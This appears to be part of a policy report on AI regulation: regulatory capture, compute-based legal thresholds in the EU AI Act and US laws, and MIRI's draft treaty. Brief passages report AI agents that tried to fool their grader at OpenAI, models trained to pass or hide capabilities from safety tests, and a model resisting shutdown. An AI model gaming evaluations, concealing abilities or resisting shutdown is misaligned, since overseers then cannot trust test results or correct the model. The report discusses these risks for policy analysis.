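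Some of the pro-safety money comes from the industry as well. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections. Stricter rules might suit Anthropic better than its rivals, so its support for them deserves the same scrutiny as opposition from others. Elections are the most visible part of politics, but companies that lost in November can still shape the technical rules an agency writes two years later, when hardly any voters are watching.

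### New names for the safety institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mission, saying it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept many of the same staff and continued the work most relevant to catastrophe, which was studying whether people could lose control of AI systems.

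The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new duties, including acting as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because it examines companies' products while defending those companies abroad, it has some of the conflict the Atomic Energy Commission had when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

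Neither change proves capture, because newly elected governments could have wanted both without any prompting. In 2024, leading AI companies had joined a public appeal for Congress to make the American institute permanent. They may have valued its work, but Olney would also have advised them to support it, since it had no power to stop them from releasing anything.

### Safety policies that companies rewrite

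A company's own safety policy is easier to change than an agency's mission, because the people it restrains can rewrite it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It revised the policy several times, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. The new version provides for a delay if Anthropic both leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. This is an example of competitive erosion, since the company argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers carried on.

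OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main dangers in its framework.

Some revisions expanded policies rather than weakening them. In 2025, Google DeepMind updated its framework to cover the risks of harmful manipulation and of a model that might resist being shut down. In the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, with outside review of some of them. Companies seem more willing to publish extra information than to keep promises that could make them fall behind competitors.

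### When insiders learn the test

An agency can try to prevent drift by writing down its criteria and recording every decision. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) shows how this can backfire when governments use AI to help make official decisions. Records make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but if the criteria are stable, officials in a later government can submit a draft decision, see whether it passes review, and revise it until a harmful version passes.

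If each draft has a chance *h* of passing and staying in force long enough to do harm, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts does so is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *h* is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten drafts and 63% for a hundred. The table uses invented numbers to show how this risk combines with the risk of open abuse.

| Review system | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
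|---|---|---|---|
| Few records, loose criteria | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Better records, firmer criteria | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| Full records, fixed criteria | 5% | 25% | 29% |
| Full records, limited chances to learn the criteria | 5% | 12% | 16% |

The change from the second row to the third makes the agency easier to audit but also more dangerous. Peterson therefore recommends limiting how many drafts officials can test, separating the reviewers from those who carry out decisions, and making harmful decisions quick to reverse. A temporary rush to automate can do lasting damage, because later governments may find it too expensive to rebuild a risky system completely.

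No data supports the model yet, and Peterson accepts that clear criteria could also shrink the grey area that insiders exploit. If the criteria were secret, people couldn't recognise a breach and so couldn't resist it together. Peterson writes about governments, but the same problem arises with companies. A developer that can run a safety test thousands of times in private can train an AI model to pass it.

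### Remedies and their record

Separating the duty to promote an industry from the duty to keep it safe removes a regulator's excuse for favouring the industry, but not the pressure to do so. Congress took away the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, long before the 737 MAX crashes. Japan left its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until the Fukushima accident of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry then concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. Research described by Moss and Carpenter found that, before the 2010 Gulf oil spill, American voters and legislators had also wanted more oil and had given the agency overseeing offshore drilling conflicting aims. Separation therefore looks necessary for an AI regulator, but far from sufficient.

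Independent funding protects an agency from a legislature that wants to cut its budget, but the source of the money matters. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. In return the FDA accepted deadlines, and Carpenter and other researchers later found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The industry also helps negotiate the terms every five years. A levy on AI developers would be safer if the law fixed the rate and the companies had no say in how fast the agency worked.

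The evidence for limiting which industry jobs officials can take after they leave is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whom Wei and colleagues cite, found that American patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. But research on lawyers at the US financial regulator found that those who left to defend companies had been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being tough was a way to show their skill. A long ban on all industry jobs would also put off many of the people an AI agency needs. It seems better to bar officials for a few years from joining a company whose products they have judged.

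The case for regulators employing their own technical experts is stronger. Expertise is one of the clearest differences between the FDA and weaker agencies, and a shortage of engineers was one reason the FAA relied on Boeing. Britain's AI institute hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who could challenge the companies but may also have brought the companies' outlook with them. Moss and Carpenter report a proposal for agencies to offer specialists whole careers outside the industry. That will be expensive in AI, where companies pay far more than governments.

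Rival oversight bodies can catch each other's mistakes. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the plane within about a day and European regulators followed, while the FAA waited until the third day. But rivalry fails if companies can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American banks changed their legal form to get a more lenient regulator. Dividing scarce experts among several agencies could also leave each more dependent on the industry. Two AI regulators would work better if each could stop a release and both had access to the same test results.

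All of these remedies could go too far, because regulators also learn from close contact with industry. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, since companies know things about their systems that nobody else does. In a complex field, even a regulator that honestly pursues the public interest may have to rely on companies' information, and Moss and Carpenter accept that this can be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. The FDA meets drug companies throughout a drug's development and tells them what evidence it wants, but its own scientists then examine the data and decide. The FAA, by contrast, let Boeing's employees make many of the findings themselves, so when Boeing withheld something, often nobody outside the company could notice.

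## Whether legal triggers can keep up with the technology

A regulator can act only on the models its law covers, so even one with excellent scientists can spend its time on the wrong models. A *regulatory trigger* is the measurable condition that brings a model or company under a rule. Most laws aimed at the most powerful AI use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as the trigger. If training compute stops being a good indicator of how dangerous a model is, companies will still file the reports the law requires, but those reports may omit the most dangerous models.

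American export controls on computers also fell behind the technology. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, and the rules defined "fast" by the number of operations a machine could do in a second. By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded one of the limits, and Apple used this in an advertisement. The government raised the limits repeatedly and switched to a new measure in 2006. The limits covered machines that hardly mattered but missed an important way of getting computing power, since a foreign buyer could link several slower machines, none of which needed a licence, to do the work of a fast one.

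### Where the lines are

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, official text as of July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was a little below what the best model of that time required.

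President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also use 10²⁶, and California applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Starting in 2027, a California state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

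### More models cross the line

Developers' computing budgets grow every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and two of those with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed these thresholds by the end of 2028.

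| Line | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| One-tenth of the largest training run to date | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

They first projected the total computing power the world would use for AI, assuming it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4) and the growth of training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3), with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided this share among large and small models as in the past. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute. Each year adds more models above a fixed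 compute threshold than the year before because the largest models keep growing, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest hardly changes.

Kumar and Manning's estimates are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. They include models that companies may never offer in Europe, but leave out existing models that other companies modify, some of which the law may cover. Their data also omit many lesser-known models, which matters more as a threshold falls further below the largest models.

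Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate in between, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Epoch AI's range for 2030 is wide, from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

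Epoch AI's list of existing models ends in mid-2025, which is too early to test either forecast. It has 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude is speculative.

The list also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which side of a line a model is on. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers it from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would put it at 8.4 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's line. But Epoch AI placed it at the line because it did better than an earlier model of that size.

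Officials can demand better records than outsiders get, but they need people to check them. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If all 165 models in the median forecast came under the Act, each member would be responsible for four or five. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter objecting that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations and calling for the EU to build the capacity to verify their claims about compute.

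### Dangerous models stay below it

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too little, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability falls by a factor of three every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/3ᵗ after *t* years. This reaches 10²⁵ when *t* = ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1 years. A developer could then build a model with that ability using a tenth of the compute that triggers California's law.

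The assumed rate is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI and MIT found that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
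| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |

Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed legal threshold badly out of date within one parliamentary term. The estimate only covers the period up to 2023, before several newer methods became common, so it may not describe current progress well.

Epoch AI argues, in an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, that lowering the compute threshold on a schedule to match steady efficiency gains would not be enough, because developers have also changed how they build models. When the EU drafted its law, *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training compute. Developers now also train models to reason through problems step by step, which adds much more ability per operation. OpenAI's o1 answered 77% of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared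 with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so o1 would have taken about 4.2 × 10²⁵ at most and stayed below a threshold of 10²⁶ despite the improvement.

*Distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates a bigger gap. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's ability for 3% of its training compute. Those figures come from a small and old language model, but if the same ratio held for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, its imitator would need 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Most rules count only the compute used to train the imitator itself, although much of what it learned came from the larger model. The EU also includes the compute that developers spend on generating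 artificial training data, while Biden's order left it out, so the same model could have had a different total under each.

A threshold based on training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. A model performs better if it can think for longer, search the web or run its own code, and none of this adds to its training compute. The computers needed to run models this way are becoming plentiful. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its total computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

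Epoch AI still does not recommend abandoning compute as a measure. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is roughly comparable across companies. The most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, even if it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

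### Should the line go up or down?

Regulators who want to keep an AI compute threshold up to date have to decide whether to raise it as training runs grow or lower it as training becomes more efficient. The EU agreed on its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023. If the threshold had risen with the largest training runs, which grow about 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's median projection, it would have reached about 10²⁷ by December 2026. If it had fallen in step with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it would be about 3.7 × 10²³ by the same date, lower by a factor of about 2,600.

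Neither a training-compute threshold of 10²⁷ nor one of 10²³ is obviously right. The higher threshold would cover a manageable number of models but exempt many that are far more capable than anything that existed when the EU wrote the law. The lower one would be closer to the level of capability the law originally targeted, but Epoch AI had already identified at least 324 models likely to be above it by May 2025, and most of them surely posed no threat.

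Whether a legal threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. If officials want to examine new models because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise as the largest models grow. If they want to keep a known danger out of people's hands, such as help with making a pandemic virus, it should fall as that ability gets cheaper to develop. People who agree that a threshold is outdated can therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

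### The EU's chance to update

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and it has no deadline.

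By mid-2025 the European Commission was under pressure to revise the threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Some in the industry proposed 10²⁶. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers contest the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025.

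Nearly seven months after that date, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, even though tens of models were about to cross it (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). As far as public reports show, it had not announced a new threshold by late November. Uuk's summary of that month's meeting between the Commission and national governments covers many topics, but not the threshold.

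Over the same period, the EU changed much of the rest of the Act through the slower process of passing a new law. The Commission proposed this law, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, shows that the law amended Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51. The law's most important change was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

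The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission requested the standards in 2023 and that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published one standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. It would have been unreasonable to punish companies for failing to meet unfinished requirements. But industry representatives help write the standards, so if late standards lead to late duties, companies that dislike a duty have little reason to hurry. The law also lets the Commission issue its own specifications when standards are missing, which could have reduced the need for a delay.

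Entrenchment through a two-thirds majority requirement would not have prevented the postponement. The European Parliament backed its version of the postponement by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

The episode partly supports the fear that people will use flexibility to weaken a rule. The EU used its power to delay, as many companies wanted, but not the power it had created to keep the threshold accurate. However, most of the pressure was to raise the threshold, so by leaving it unchanged the Commission kept the rule broader than France and Germany wanted. The Omnibus also strengthened parts of the Act by banning AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, giving the EU's AI Office more inspection powers, and requiring the EU to fund the office adequately.

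Which part changed did not depend on how easy it was to change. Thousands of companies had to comply with the high-risk duties and could see what a delay would save them. Far fewer would gain from a higher threshold, and hardly anyone had a direct financial interest in a lower one. A future law could make the threshold harder to neglect by requiring the regulator to review it every year and publish its reasons for changing it or leaving it alone.

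### What else could trigger a rule

Legislators have alternatives to a fixed number, and the AI Act already uses two of them alongside its threshold.

| Trigger | How easy is it to measure? | How might a developer avoid it? | How quickly does it decay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | Fairly easy with access to records, and known before training | Distil a larger model, or use more compute after training | Tenfold in about two years |
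| Share of the largest training run | Harder, because officials must know about everyone's largest run | The same ways, or wait for a rival to raise the line | Number of models stays steady, but known dangers soon escape |
| Company's revenue or spending | Easy, from accounts | Move the work to a separate company | Slowly, until small companies can build dangerous models |
| Test of dangerous abilities | Hard, and only once a model exists | Train the model to hide what it can do | Slowly, if testers keep up with new tools and methods |
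| Decision by an official | Depends on the official's evidence and staff | Lobby, or challenge the decision in court | As fast as the agency loses its experts or its nerve |

A relative line would keep the number of covered models manageable. If Kumar and Manning are right that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, the EU's evaluation unit would have more than two people for each, although Epoch AI's projections for 2030 range from three such models to 56. But dangerous models would be more likely to fall below a relative line. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the world's largest model falls below a tenth of the record about 18 months after its release. Suppose a dangerous ability takes exactly enough compute to reach the line this year. Next year the line will be 4.6 times higher and the ability will take a third as much compute, so a developer could build it with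 about one-fourteenth of the compute that triggers the rule.

A law with a relative threshold could keep old models covered by judging each model only at its release. Epoch AI does this when it defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest when they came out. Such a law would not cover a new, smaller model with the same abilities as an older covered one. Relative thresholds are therefore better suited to a duty to test the newest models than to a lasting ban.

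Triggers based on the company avoid many of the arguments about what to count. If a rule covers everything a large developer makes, the developer can't avoid it by distilling its biggest model into a small one. But these triggers can miss other developers. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would fall below a revenue threshold, so spending on AI research is probably a better measure. Neither measure would catch a small group that copies a published model and trains it to do something dangerous, and more groups will be able to do this as training gets cheaper.

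Capability tests come closest to measuring what people worry about. Article 51 allows them, since a model can be classed as a systemic risk for its capabilities even if its training compute is below the threshold. But officials can't test a model to decide whether to stop a training run that hasn't begun, whereas developers know their planned compute in advance. Officials would also have to repeat the tests after release, because new tools can make an old model more capable. And the agents that tried to fool their grader at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that some models may not show testers everything they can do.

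Officials who can designate individual models can handle cases that a formula misses. The Commission may classify a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, considering factors such as how many businesses use it. A distilled model with a small training budget could come under the Act this way.

Developers, in turn, can ask for a model to be removed from the class. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says that a developer must notify the EU within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require the developer to show this from the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Act therefore has a remedy for each kind of error, but the one for harmless models will probably work better, because a company has lawyers and a financial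 reason to get its model out of the class, while nobody outside the Commission has a comparable incentive to get a dangerous model in.

The law could combine these triggers by using a low compute threshold only to decide who must notify the regulator, and basing the expensive duties on tests or an official's decision. Notification costs developers little, so they would have less reason to lobby for a higher threshold. The regulator would also hear about many models that are too small for today's thresholds, most of which would need only a quick look. To avoid missing dangerous models when staff are short, the law could apply the full duties by default to any model that performs above a set level on a dangerous-ability test, until the regulator decides otherwise. A backlog would then delay the developer rather than exempt its model.

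## How current proposals for AI institutions provide for the long run

A rule with a well-chosen trigger will still fail if nobody can agree to update it, or if the people it restrains can easily leave. Some recent proposals are specific enough to check for both problems. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

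### The MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be in the building. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into more efficient training and anything that made violations harder to detect.

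An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would start with the United States and China as its only members and make every decision by consensus. Below it, a technical body would update the thresholds, but either power could veto the changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could amend the treaty without a vote of the treaty's other members, who could only make recommendations. The Council would also have to hold a review conference every three years.

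This resembles the division between a firm ban and adjustable details that supporters of amendable rules recommend. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. A fixed limit gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient, so a deadlock helps whichever power wants a weaker limit. The 30-day rule has the same flaw, since a power that dislikes an emergency limit only has to wait a month for it to lapse. It would be safer for emergency restrictions to continue until both powers agreed to lift them, although that might make it harder for them to agree on who should run the technical body.

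### Policing the two powers

The Council also has to agree before inspectors can make a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The draft borrows these visits from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft also requires consensus to find a member in violation, so the Council could not punish either of the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

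Three other checks don't need the Council's consent. Each power would have inspectors at declared facilities, each would keep spying on the other, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Article XII also lets any member act alone to stop a dangerous project, starting with sanctions and using cyberattacks or air strikes only as a last resort. Members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a government may not keep that promise after its data centre is bombed. MIRI's *Summary* replies that states already act against threats to their security regardless of treaties. The draft would at least require an attacker to explain its actions publicly and to stop once the threat had gone.

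### The price of leaving

The treaty has no end date. A member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining members could still attack a former member that tried to build a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those of earlier treaties, and that penalties did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main difficulty is that the departing government has to cooperate. A government willing to surrender its chips has little reason to leave, and one that wants to use them will probably refuse to hand them over, or cheat without giving notice of withdrawal.

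They mention some stronger devices but leave them out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could keep important computers in third countries. Either device would work without the cooperation of a power that left the agreement. But a switch meant to punish cheating could also be used to cripple a rival that had complied, so each power would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated dispute.

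### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately, but said that governments did not intend to. They concede that technical advances could defeat it. If someone trains a dangerous model before the agreement begins, limits on training will come too late, and governments will also have to control how people use existing models. A new kind of AI that needed few chips would be an even bigger problem, because the agreement relies mainly on tracking chips to detect violations.

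The draft also lets members keep their existing chips. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to respond. But people would lose the AI they already use. The draft accepts a shorter warning in exchange for wider support, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly inspectors can notice a breach.

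### Three American bills

A country can pass laws without a foreign rival's consent, although those laws can't bind the rival. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

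The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to test models.

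The FRONTIER Act therefore falls short of what many campaigners want. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and others asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Anthropic, meanwhile, circulated its own bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. After the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic was trying to influence policy, which is not yet capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the episode shows how early companies start trying to shape a bill's most important clauses.

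Another bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A later Congress could repeal the ban like any other law, so the sponsors can only hope that it will be permanent.

### The Manchester Compact

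The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Countries have yet to negotiate the terms that would determine how long that commitment lasts.

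A statement of principles could still be useful. MIRI's suggested path to its treaty begins with a joint declaration by heads of state, followed by information sharing and then joint trials of inspection methods. But countries would have to take the later steps, and a declaration that satisfies everyone may reduce the pressure to do so.

| | MIRI draft | Three US bills | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
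| Who can amend it? | The United States and China together | Congress, while officials settle many details | Presumably the governments that join |
| Must anyone review it? | Yes, every three years | SAFE's sponsors promise that it will adapt | To be negotiated |
| What happens if talks fail? | Old limits continue, emergency changes lapse | State laws still apply | National laws still apply |
| Who verifies? | Both powers' inspectors and intelligence agencies | Government evaluators (SAFE) or independent organisations (MONITOR, FRONTIER) | Independent checkers, not yet chosen |
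| What does leaving cost? | Large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Companies can't withdraw, but Congress can repeal | To be negotiated |
| What protects it from capture? | Rival inspectors, protected whistleblowers | Stronger state laws, outside testers in two bills | Disclosure of risks and incidents |

We can compare the MIRI draft with the SAFE AI Act by imagining how each would respond to three shocks. The verdicts below are this report's analysis of the proposals' terms, not the drafters' own claims.

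### If the trailing party takes the lead

If China overtook the United States in AI, the main safeguard in the MIRI draft would be its consensus rule. The United States would keep its veto however far it fell behind, so it would not have to rely only on China's promise of restraint. The draft also sets the same training limits for both powers, so they would have no shares to renegotiate, whereas Japan and the Western navies did.

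The rule stops working once the leading power decides to break the treaty. A veto in the Council can't stop a secret training run, and the leading power could use its own veto to keep inspectors out. Threats of sabotage or air strikes would also be less believable against a stronger country. A third country would be a different problem, because it could join the Council only if both powers agreed. Scher and colleagues expect that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years if the two powers paused without enforcing the limits on everyone else.

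The SAFE AI Act would still work well if one American company overtook another, since both would face the same regulator. If a Chinese company took the lead, American developers would say that every limit on their progress helped China, which would put pressure on the regulator to relax its limits on the growth of capabilities. The regulator could do this without a vote in Congress, because the bill authorizes these limits but does not set them.

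### If a dangerous model needs a tenth of the computation

If training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls 27-fold in the three years between review conferences. A single discovery can produce much of that drop at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

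Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ operations when the treaty begins. The largest cluster that anyone may keep unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, would take four years to train it at half the chips' maximum speed. If the requirement fell to 10²³ operations, the same cluster would take less than five months. The technical body could restore the four-year margin by cutting the limit to 1.6 chips. If the requirement fell tenfold again, it would have to cut the limit to 0.16 of a chip, roughly one home computer by MIRI's figures.

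The treaty's limit would therefore reach home computers after about four years if efficiency kept improving at the usual rate. The treaty relies on its research restrictions to slow that improvement. If the restrictions halved the rate of improvement, the limit would reach home computers after about eight years instead. The restrictions fail where a few people can make progress on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small projects would be hard to detect. They also say that monitoring consumer computers would be undesirable even if it were possible.

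The SAFE AI Act relies more on testing models, and tests don't become less accurate as training gets cheaper. Its weakness is that the government can put evaluators inside a handful of companies, but many more could afford to train a dangerous model if it cost a tenth as much. Delay would make this worse, because most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the computation needed to train such a model fell threefold each year, it would have fallen by a factor of five by then.

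### If a hostile government takes office

If a new American or Chinese government thought the MIRI treaty was a mistake, it could not loosen the limits alone or wait for them to expire, because the treaty has no expiry date. Large training runs would still need approval from the other power's inspectors. These clauses would hold as long as the government wanted to avoid an open breach.

The weakest clause in this case has the Council, which decides by consensus, adopt the technical body's budget. A hostile government could therefore cut off the money without leaving the treaty. It could also refuse to agree on a new director or let every emergency change lapse. The ban would remain in force, but the people who updated and monitored it would leave. The two powers could prevent this by agreeing that last year's budget continues automatically until they adopt a new one.

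A government might also keep the treaty but abuse it. The draft lets officials track AI chips, interview researchers and monitor where they work, powers that would be useful to an authoritarian leader. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls as safeguards, which would have to be in place before a hostile government took power.

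The SAFE AI Act depends more heavily on who is in office. The Commerce Secretary decides whether to block a model, and the president chooses the Commerce Secretary. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the department's AI centre, supposedly an independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". But officials who can update a standard for new technology can usually also change it to suit a new president.

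Two parts of the bill would survive better. States could keep stronger laws, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. Victims could sue without the secretary's permission, but liability would fail in the worst cases, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and there might be nobody left to sue. The MONITOR Act has a better default if the government neglects its job, because unlicensed models stay off the market, but it offers little protection if the government approves everything.

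### How long does it have to last?

Scher and colleagues intend the MIRI draft to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, so its defenders can reply that it doesn't need to survive every shock for a century. A shorter lifespan is much easier to achieve. An institution as fragile as a typical national constitution is very unlikely to last a century, but it has an 83% chance of lasting five years and a 48% chance of lasting twenty.

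However, they think five years might not be enough and a halt could have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can prevent misuse. They leave the exact conditions open. The Council would decide, and either power could prolong the ban by insisting that the problem was unsolved. A power that was behind might do this to gain time to catch up.

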